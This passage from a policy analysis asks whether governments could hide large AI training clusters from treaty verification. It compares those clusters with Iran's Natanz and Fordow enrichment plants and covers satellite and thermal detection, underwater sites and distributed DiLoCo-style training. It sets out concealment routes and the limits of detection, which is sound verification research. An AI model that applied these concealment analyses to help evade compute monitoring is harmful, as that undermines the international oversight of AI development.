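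The largest AI data centers are getting easier to see. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the computing capacity of the world's largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cluster of fixed size therefore becomes harder to pick out each year from the growing number of ordinary data centers.

### Pictures against announcements

Owners of commercial data centers also have reasons to mislead the public, though usually by exaggerating. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images with official accounts for one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis.

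Khazna, a large data center company in the Gulf, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each and a footprint of 100,000 square meters. A satellite picture from the day before shows a new perimeter and disturbed ground, which confirms that work had begun. Construction yards had been visible since May, before any official announcement of the location.

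On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture from April 3 shows that crews had not finished laying the foundations. In late August, the metal framework was nearly complete, and parts of the foundation at the eastern end were still bare. The Federation allows that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures," but it is hard to think of a meaning that fits the pictures. Khazna had also promised that the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025. By April it was talking about finishing an initial phase in December 2026.

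The other case is the first Colossus, where photographs taken from an airplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for only 15 temporary ones, so the company had reason to keep the number quiet. It started removing turbines after public complaints and received approval for 15 permanent ones in July. A satellite picture that October showed 12. The Federation points out that people could also have counted the turbines in satellite pictures, but the first discovery came from a chartered flight over a site that local people were already worried about.

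Estimating the site's power from pictures required information from the local utility, which had published a picture labeling one substation at 8 megawatts and a planned one at 150. A third substation later appeared that was about the same size as the second, so an analyst could guess another 150, for a total of about 300 megawatts. The utility's statements agree with this. Without the labels, the analyst could have measured a substation's area but would not have known how much electricity passed through it. Epoch AI's cooling method gave a much wider range, 200 to 500 megawatts.

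The Federation concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding unknown data centers, because many of the buildings look too generic. Habib made the same point about centrifuge plants in 2007. Thermal images may help. In March 2026 the British company SatVu launched a satellite that can measure heat in patches about 3.5 meters across, fine enough in principle to show warm roofs, chillers and substations. Makhijani and colleagues treated 27 megawatts as a minimum for detecting a plant by its heat. Horinger's facility power is at least seven times that, and Colossus 2's is about forty times that.

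Neither case tests these methods against an owner determined to hide a data center. Khazna wanted customers to believe it had built more than it had, and xAI's extra turbines stood in the open. Iran covered its halls with earth and gave local officials a false story about deserts. If a company or government did the same with a data center, Epoch AI would have fewer of the permits and announcements it relies on to check the pictures.

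### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran attacked three data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against it. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

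Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War* reported that Amazon first said "objects" had struck a site in the Emirates, causing sparks and a fire. A day later the company confirmed that the objects were drones. In a statement carried by Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), it described structural damage and disrupted power. Water from the fire suppression systems damaged more of the equipment.

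Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into separate groups of data centers, so customers can switch to another group if one fails. The strikes took two of the three groups in the Emirates offline, a failure beyond what many customers prepare for. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* counted roughly 60 disrupted Amazon services. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages at banks and payment companies. Ride-sharing and food delivery services were also disrupted.

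Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. This may have been partly a justification after the fact, but it had some basis. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the American military uses Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, although the military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. Iran also threatened other data centers in the region.

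The Gulf data centers hit in 2026 were general cloud facilities, not sites on the scale of Colossus 2 or clusters known to be training a leading model. As targets, though, they have much in common with such a cluster. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that data centers are costly to conceal, and that losing the cooling system, transformers or generators can stop a large cluster. Natanz had a similar weakness in its power supply. But the United States used its heaviest bombs on the Iranian halls, while drones were enough to put Amazon's buildings out of service.

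Stronger walls would offer only limited protection. Brookings lists reinforced or underground buildings, air defenses and drone jamming as possible defenses, but warns that all are expensive and may fail against a long campaign by cheap drones or an attack on the power supply. At Colossus 2, an attacker could target the turbines, batteries, grid connection or rows of fans without touching the building that holds the chips. An underground hall would still need most of that equipment on the surface.

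### Threatening data centers to deter a rival

A year before the attacks in the Gulf, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that vulnerable data centers might keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In both, fear of the other side's response is supposed to hold each state back.

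Their argument starts from the claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all mental work, could let one state dominate the others. Rivals would see a project to build it as a threat to their survival and try to stop it. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike the data centers. Since each state knows its rivals can do this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. The authors think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the major AI powers are already in this position.

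A state making such a threat has to know roughly how far a rival's project has progressed and where its computers are. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore emphasize espionage, transparency and verification. For sites like Colossus 2 and Horinger, the location is easier to learn than the progress, since anyone can look it up.

The contents of the campuses are much harder to observe, and critics have concentrated on this problem. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states watching each other's progress toward superintelligence, which is harder to do reliably than its proponents acknowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the limits that would trigger an attack are unclear and impossible to monitor, and expresses doubt that sabotage could stop a rival's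 progress.

The objection is serious at Colossus 2 because three companies use the site, and satellite images can show that the fans are turning but not what the chips are computing. Even Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a given data center, or how much of it. A crucial advance in algorithms might not change the buildings at all.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that states will make these threats of sabotage whether or not the conditions are ideal. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, and that capable states would threaten any project they saw as an imminent danger to them. The practical task is then to make the standoff stable.

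This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks states could simply opt out, but it doesn't remove the problem of observation and may make it worse. If a government will attack whatever it perceives as an imminent threat, a mistaken perception could start a war, and a well-hidden project would escape the threat of attack. Better monitoring would reduce both dangers, which is presumably why the original proposal asks for it.

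Monitoring has a drawback for the state being watched, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that under such a regime, the security of AI projects has to be strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and sabotage them. It is not obvious that any level of security does both. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is more sympathetic to deterrence, warns that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would have only missiles to threaten with. Firing them at a nuclear power's data center could lead to nuclear war. The paper also predicts that training spread across many locations will eventually make big data centers unnecessary, which would leave states without an obvious target to threaten.

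The Gulf strikes showed that a state would bomb a data center, but they are weak evidence for deterrence because Iran was already at war and was retaliating, not enforcing a limit on AI. An attack in peacetime would be a far bigger step, and it could be self-defeating. By bombing Natanz and Fordow, the attackers lost the inspectors' reports they had relied on. Similarly, a country whose data center a rival destroyed would have good reason to stop announcing where it was building the next one.

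## A large training cluster placed in the Iranian halls

A government that kept its data centers secret would still need buildings to house them. Natanz and Fordow are good test cases because the size of their halls is public, so anyone can work out how many AI chips would fit in them, how much electricity the chips would use, and how conspicuous the site would be.

### Six sites on the same measures

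The table compares three centrifuge plants with three sizes of training cluster. Habib's reference plant is his example of a small secret site. Fordow and Natanz appear as Iran planned them, filled with its older centrifuges. The gigawatt campus is a scaled version of SpaceX's buildings in Memphis. "Est." marks an estimate, and unmarked entries are design figures or true by definition.

| Site | Power | Floor area | Power per square meter | Output in a year |
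|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habib's reference plant, 1,000 centrifuges | 0.2 MW | 500 m² | 400 W | 25 kg of 90 percent uranium |
| Fordow, about 3,000 centrifuges | 0.3–0.9 MW (est.) | 3,250 m² | 90–280 W (est.) | 1,300–2,400 SWU (est.), or about 30 kg of weapon-grade uranium from low-enriched feed |
| Natanz, 50,000 centrifuges | 5–15 MW (est.) | 45,000–65,000 m² (est.) | 80–330 W (est.) | 22,000–40,000 SWU (est.) |
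| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10–15 MW (est.) | 2,000 m² (est.) | 5–7.5 kW (est.) | 1.3 × 10^26 operations (est.) |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 130–150 MW (est.) | 20,000 m² (est.) | 6.5–7.5 kW (est.) | 1.3 × 10^27 operations (est.) |
| Gigawatt campus | 1,000 MW | 170,000 m² (est.) | 6 kW (est.) | 1.1 × 10^28 operations (est.) |

The low figures for enrichment output at Fordow and Natanz use Barzashka's 0.44 SWU per machine per year. The high figures use 0.8, which Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* estimates for the same type of centrifuge in a cascade. The figures for the clusters' output assume that each H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second and that the software achieves 40 percent of that all year.

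Scher and Thiergart estimate from Nvidia's server data sheet that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) start from about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and reach about 150 by adding ordinary processors, power supplies and network equipment. Neither figure seems to include cooling. On land, Epoch AI's usual allowance of 20 to 40 percent would bring the total to about 155 to 210 megawatts. But Habib's 200 watts per centrifuge also leaves out cooling, so 130 to 150 megawatts is the fairer comparison with his plant.

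### Floor area is not the barrier

The floor area for the clusters comes from an estimate by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). He estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, or about five chips per square meter. Fordow and Natanz have room for about one centrifuge per square meter.

At that density, Fordow's 3,250 square meters would hold about 16,000 H100s. Iran Watch's *Natanz* lists the two large halls at Natanz as about 160 by 170 meters each, or 54,000 square meters together, which is near the middle of the published range. Halls of that size would hold about 270,000 H100s, or between 225,000 and 325,000 across the full range of measurements. Even 225,000 H100s would have nearly three times the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger.

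Clymer's figure of 2,000 square meters is a single estimate, but it implies 5 to 7.5 kilowatts per square meter, which is consistent with the Memphis buildings' need for about 6. Pipes, transformers and corridors would also take up some of an underground hall, but even if they took half the space, Natanz would still hold more than 100,000 chips.

Digging would not stop a government either. A hall for 100,000 H100s needs about six times Fordow's floor area, but less than half the area Iran excavated at Natanz. The smallest useful centrifuge plant is far smaller. Even by Iran Watch's figure, which is about twice Habib's, a plant with 1,000 centrifuges would cover about 1,100 square meters, or two and a half basketball courts.

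### Power and heat

With 16,000 H100s, Fordow would need 21 to 24 megawatts, about 25 to 80 times as much as the enrichment plant Iran built there. A cluster at Natanz would need roughly 290 to 490 megawatts, compared with 5 to 15 for the enrichment plant.

The gap in power use is widest between the smallest enrichment plant worth hiding and a large cluster. Habib's plant makes enough uranium for one bomb a year on 0.2 megawatts, less than 200 American homes use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s uses 130 to 150 megawatts, about 700 times as much and enough for around 130,000 homes.

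Nearly all of this power becomes heat, and the mountain would remove little of it because rock conducts heat slowly. If Fordow's halls ran 30 degrees Celsius warmer than the surrounding rock, then by a rough calculation the rock would be absorbing only about 0.1 megawatts after a year. That might be a useful share of the heat from a 0.3-megawatt enrichment plant, but it is less than 1 percent of the heat from 16,000 H100s.

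Ventilation alone could hardly remove the rest of the heat. If the air warmed by 15 degrees, it would have to flow at about 1,200 cubic meters per second, enough to replace all the air in the halls every 16 seconds. Water can carry the same heat through much narrower pipes, but cooling towers or chillers would have to release it outside the mountain, and analysts look for those in satellite pictures.

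If Fordow were filled with AI chips, it would give off just under 27 megawatts of heat, which Makhijani and colleagues treated as the minimum for detecting a plant by its heat. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would give off about five times that minimum. Larger openings to release the heat would also make the site more vulnerable to attack. The United States attacked Fordow through its ventilation shafts in 2025.

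### What a small plant's electricity could train

One can also estimate how much AI training a government could do with the electricity of an easily hidden enrichment plant. The 0.2 megawatts of electricity for such a plant would run about 150 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. Whether 150 H100s matter depends on the limit an agreement sets.

Proposed limits on the computation in a training run vary a thousandfold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI development, four of which name such a limit. A 2025 draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10^25, and separate proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre set it at 10^27.

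The next table shows how long a site with 0.2 megawatts for its computing equipment would take to reach each of these and to complete a run of 3 × 10^26. The last column shows the power needed to finish the same run in one year with H100s.

| Size of training run | 150 H100s | Chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | Chips as efficient as Google Omaha's in 2028 | Power to finish in a year with H100s |
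|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 0.10–0.12 MW |
| 10^25 | 5 years | 3.4 years | 1.7 years | 1.0–1.2 MW |
| 3 × 10^26 | 158 years | 101 years | 52 years | 31–36 MW |
| 10^27 | 530 years | 340 years | 170 years | 103–119 MW |

The two middle columns repeat the calculation for newer chips. Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, so 0.2 megawatts would power 235 of them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts a Nebraska data center at about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. The projected site would use 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 0.2 megawatts would power about 460. A government limited to Huawei's chips could power only about 95 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency, and a run of 10^24 operations would take ten months.

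All these times may be twice as long as necessary. Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let an H100 perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. With 8-bit numbers and the Omaha chips of 2028, a 0.2-megawatt site could reach 10^24 operations in about a month.

Energy is a better basis for the comparison than power, because an operator can reduce power by running fewer machines for longer. Habib's plant uses about 1,750 megawatt-hours to make the uranium for one bomb. A training run of 10^24 operations on H100s uses less, 900 to 1,040 megawatt-hours. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations uses 270,000 to 310,000 megawatt-hours, enough to make the uranium for more than 150 bombs.

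Under a training limit of 10^24 FLOP, an AI site could be about as hard to find as a small centrifuge plant. Fordow's electricity supply would run 200 to 690 H100s, which could exceed that limit in six weeks to five months. A limit of 10^27 FLOP makes hidden sites of this kind less worrying. Even with the 5 to 15 megawatts of a full Natanz, H100s would need 7 to 24 years to reach it, and few governments would wait that long for a model that would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

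Some of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster can compute. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters above 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and require licenses from 10^17, or about 100 H100s. Aguirre's two thresholds are ten times as high. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters with as few as 16 H100s, which use about a tenth as much power as Habib's plant.

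Small sites will also be able to do more over time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year, and the projection for Omaha implies nearly the same rate. If only chips improved, it would take about 14 years before 0.2 megawatts could power the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. If algorithms also kept improving about threefold a year, 0.2 megawatts would be enough after a little over four years to train what 100,000 H100s can train today. These estimates extrapolate both trends a long way. Leading developers would have moved on to stronger models by then, but that would not help if an agreement were meant to prevent one particular dangerous ability.

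### How small a site satellites can find

Clymer also produced the best public test of satellite detection. In 2025 he published a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites had been labeled a small university cluster.

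This is encouraging for large sites, but the test used data centers that nobody was trying to hide. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. A country-wide search would cover an enormous number of warehouses and factories, so a program that wrongly flagged even a small fraction of them could leave inspectors with more buildings than they could visit.

The 10-megawatt boundary makes physical sense because operators use different cooling equipment for clusters of different sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment for clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents with the equipment on ordinary American buildings.

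A site with 10,000 chips, which produce about 10 megawatts of heat, normally has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. About 43 percent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square meters is therefore unusual enough to attract attention.

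At 1,000, the usual equipment is an air-cooled chiller, a long box on the roof or on a concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have them. At 100, the whole cluster fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. An analyst could not identify it from its exterior.

Electricity records get less useful in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. Data centers draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and chip factories. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power.

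Thermal images show whether a site is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run continuously. SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations. However, this was the company's own demonstration, at one of the largest sites in the country. The site's owner also mines bitcoin, so heat alone would not have identified an AI cluster.

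Sensors on the ground could help with buried sites, where pictures of the roof are useless. Intelligence agencies can already detect underground construction, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that their methods could tell a data center from any other tunnel. Fans and compressors also shake the ground slightly, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that the instruments for measuring this have to be near the suspected site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Habib's idea of detecting centrifuges by their magnetic fields had the same limitation.

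Intercepting communications looks less promising. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data inside the building, but traffic with the outside world is modest and irregular, and an operator can cut it off.

### When the owner is hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out" if the owner actively conceals them, though they consider clusters at the upper end of this range difficult to hide. They judge that satellites, aircraft and electricity records would each be partly effective at detecting a concealed cluster of 100,000 and ineffective at detecting one of 10,000.

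Utilities keep records of the power they supply, so a government hiding a cluster would have reason to generate its own. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, about what 100,000 H100s need, and conclude that large-scale covert generation may be possible. Private generation would keep the cluster's power use out of utility records, but the government would also have to hide a large power plant. A thermal plant usually releases more energy as waste heat than it produces as electricity. At Colossus 2, the private gas turbines have drawn more attention to the site.

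Koopmanschap and Barten also try to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster by counting chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. This is a very loose limit on one hidden site, because a million H100s in one place would need more than a gigawatt, and their power supply and cooling would expose them long before the chip count did.

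They acknowledge that little evidence supports these thresholds. The 10,000 figure depends on Clymer's work alone, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers. They describe active concealment as under-investigated and say it is very uncertain how much it can achieve. The range of 10,000 to 100,000 is therefore a judgment about what nobody has shown to be detectable, and nobody has shown that a cluster of that size can stay hidden.

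The calculations for the Iranian halls suggest that hiding a cluster of 10,000 chips is a very different problem from hiding one of 100,000. The smaller cluster needs 10 to 15 megawatts, which is close to the upper estimate for a full Natanz and well within what an ordinary factory might use. Someone who disguised it as a factory would mainly have to explain the cooling. The owner of the larger cluster would have to explain as much heat as ten such factories produce, all coming from one place.

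Splitting the chips among several linked sites would change this calculation but require more networking and coordination. The chips could also go somewhere that absorbs heat better than rock does.

### Under the sea

The ocean offers almost unlimited cooling, so people interested in AI treaties have worried about underwater data centers. Teague and colleagues examined whether a government could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seafloor.

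An underwater data center consists of sealed capsules on the seabed, with cables to shore for power and data. Microsoft ran a 240-kilowatt one with 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander is the only commercial operator. Its newest site, off Shanghai, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and is only partly submerged. A cluster of the size Teague and colleagues considered would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Assuming 2 megawatts per capsule, it would take 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares.

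Power and cooling turn out to be the easy part. Undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and the sea disperses the heat so well that satellites would probably miss it. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the water as follows:

Temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the cluster × depth over which the water mixes)

If a compact cluster releases 200 megawatts of heat into the sea, a current of 0.17 meters per second is enough to limit the rise in surface temperature to about 0.3 degrees Celsius, which is within normal variation. Most coastal currents are faster. In very still water, such as a lake or a sheltered inlet, the same method gives a rise of about 0.7 degrees for 150 megawatts, or 2.4 degrees in summer, which a satellite would be much more likely to detect.

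Microphones might do slightly better. The transformers hum at 100 or 120 cycles per second, and Teague and colleagues calculate that a floating sensor could detect this from roughly 5 to 20 kilometers away. At that range, the sensor would usually be inside the country's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so someone would then have to send an underwater vehicle to check the source.

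Maintenance is a much bigger obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can work around many faults, but technicians often have to unplug a network connector or clean a fiber, and nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A determined government could instead install many spare parts and connections, and accept the cost and delays.

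Construction would also be conspicuous. The capsules would require the same skill in making pressure vessels as full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find ones that stop broadcasting. Once the capsules were in place, repeated repairs would bring ships back to the same spot.

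Teague and colleagues conclude that evading a treaty with an underwater site is possible, but much harder than with an underground site or a data center disguised as an industrial building. Technicians can walk into a mine or a factory, and equipment can arrive in ordinary trucks. They concede that a site on land might be easier to detect once it is running, but expect easier construction to make up for this.

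Their ranking is plausible for construction and repairs but less well supported for heat, because they did not calculate how a mine or an ordinary-looking factory would get rid of 150 megawatts. Iran had to hide the digging at Fordow for years but would have had little to hide once the centrifuges were running. A buried cluster of 100,000 H100s would have to release about 700 times as much heat as Habib's plant every day of a training run, and any disguise for its cooling equipment would have to last as long.

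## Dividing the work among many small sites

A government could spread out the heat by dividing the chips among many sites. If it split 100,000 H100s evenly among 100 sites, each would need about 1.4 megawatts, and its cooling equipment would look much like a hospital's. Iran also said it would spread out its enrichment program, although a centrifuge plant gives off little heat.

### Iran's ten announced plants

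On November 29, 2009, two months after the world learned of Fordow, Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment plants. Days earlier, the IAEA's board had called on Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any. Many in the West took the announcement as bluster. The New York Times thought Iran would probably need years, maybe decades, to carry out the plan. An official at the Institute for Science and International Security compared taking it seriously to believing in the tooth fairy, and expected one small, secret military plant instead.

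Barzashka and Oelrich, of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), did take it seriously. A week before the announcement, they had argued that Fordow was too small to be much use alone. In FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow*, Oelrich called it quite plausible that Iran had meant Fordow to be one of several secret plants, and that outsiders had found only that one. Iran had told the IAEA that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. Oelrich thought this assurance mattered because it would be almost impossible to give an innocent explanation for any plant discovered later. Barzashka thought it meant little, since Iran had its own view of when it had to declare a plant.

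In FAS's 2010 paper *The Revelation of Fordow+10*, Barzashka objected that Iran's plan for new plants could not be both an idle boast and an extreme danger. She expected Iran to declare the plants eventually, and inspectors would then notice any attempt to make bomb material there. The danger was that Iran might later expel the inspectors and enrich quickly at several protected plants, which would be harder to bomb than one.

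Iran said it would start on two of the plants in 2010, but there is little sign that the plan got far. Iran Watch counts three enrichment plants in operation in May 2025, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, and Iran had declared all three before the announcement. The only later addition is the Isfahan plant, which Iran declared in June 2025 and inspectors have never seen. This count would not include any plant that outsiders have not found.

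Barzashka and Oelrich were right that Fordow depended on other plants, but those plants did not have to be copies of it, because Iran had designed Fordow for the last stage of enrichment.

### Why enrichment divides easily

A cascade needs uranium gas, electricity and cooling, but no connection to any other cascade, so splitting a plant in two barely reduces its output. Iran Watch estimates that a plant with 1,044 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges would take at least 45 days to turn uranium enriched to 60 percent into fuel for five bombs. Two such plants together would take 23 days, and if an attacker destroyed one, the other could keep enriching.

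A state can also divide the work by stage, with one plant starting the enrichment and another finishing it. The more enriched the uranium is, the less of it has to be moved. By Iran Watch's figures, five bombs require about 22 tonnes of natural uranium, 2.1 tonnes at 5 percent enrichment or 167 kilograms at 60 percent. But each shipment could be noticed, and if the early stage is under inspection, the IAEA will notice that uranium is missing.

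### Why training divides less easily

An AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes some of the data and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups then average their results and all make the same update before moving on to the next batch. The chips exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

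These exchanges need very fast connections. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same cluster exchange tens. Over a home connection, a single exchange could take tens of minutes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers the extreme case of training a 671-billion-parameter model by the ordinary method over links of 60 megabits per second. Each of the 235,000 updates would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

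Companies can solve this by laying their own fiber. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* modeled a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated cable. The run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centers across regions.

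Dividing a training run among sites like those in Epoch AI's model would do little to hide it. Each site uses 300 to 800 megawatts, far above the roughly 10 megawatts at which satellites start to find data centers reliably. Thousands of kilometers of new cable between them would also be hard to lay unnoticed. A government that wanted to use small sites on ordinary connections would need a way to train with much less communication between sites.

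### Training with less communication

A method called DiLoCo, published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it alone for a set number of steps, on its own share of the data. The sites then combine what they have learned. In its simplest form, the update is:

New model = old model + step size × average change across the sites

Every site starts the next round from the new model. Sites that exchange updates every 100 steps instead of every step send about a hundredth as much data.

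The sites can also compress what they send. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team found that rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) got good results with 2 bits in *Covenant-72B*. Their sites sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes and carried the remainder over to later rounds, which cut the data more than 146-fold.

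Google's method also sends the model in pieces while the chips keep working. The team calculated the bandwidth eight sites would need to keep their chips busy 95 percent of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model at one second per step. Ordinary training would need 198 gigabits per second, while Google's method would need 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit rounding.

It is less certain how much splitting a run across sites lowers the model's quality. Epoch AI cites results suggesting that a run split across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much computation to match the quality of a run at one site. Extending that trend gives a factor of about 1.6 for ten sites and 2.5 for a hundred. But Google's eight-site models were about as good as ordinary ones at 9 billion parameters, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that in some settings these methods do better than ordinary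 training. The loss of quality is clearer on slow links, where *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that exchanging updates less often kept the chips busier but produced a worse model.

### The largest runs so far

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest globally distributed training run yet. The table compares it with two other runs from 2026 and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by Prime Intellect. The link speeds for Google's run come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

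| Run | Parameters | Sites | Links | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | up to 20 at a time, with at least 8 Nvidia B200s each | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Google | 12 billion | 8, in four regions of the United States | 2–5 gigabits per second | about as fast as in one data center |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors over 40 days, mostly with consumer chips | hundreds of megabits per second | 63% of a centralized H100 cluster's |
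| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | up to 14, with 112 H100s in all | internet | chips computing 82% of the time |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant-72B's 94.5 percent accounts only for time lost to communication, not for any extra training the method may require. The model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much data, although Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled.

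All these runs are tiny by the standards of the leading developers. Training a model like Covenant-72B takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the data. With 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of mid-2025. Epoch AI also found that the computation used in frontier runs had been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 used closer to 10,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Sur, 2026) describes a network for clusters of well over 100,000 chips. OpenAI and Microsoft use this network to train their latest models by the ordinary method. Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time.

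At Colossus 2's efficiency, 160 B200s would need only about 0.3 megawatts. A state could have put the whole run in one small building, so it would have had no reason to divide it. A state hiding a large cluster would need ten or a hundred sites with thousands of chips each, and none of these runs tested that. But Covenant-72B reached about half of 10^24 operations, the strictest proposed training limit, so a similar run with a little over twice the computation would break an agreement with that limit.

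Epoch AI expects bandwidth won't limit these runs anytime soon. Runs over the internet have been growing about 20-fold a year, four times as fast as frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade because their organizers would struggle to gather enough chips. A government would not depend on volunteers and could put its own chips wherever it liked, provided it could get them.

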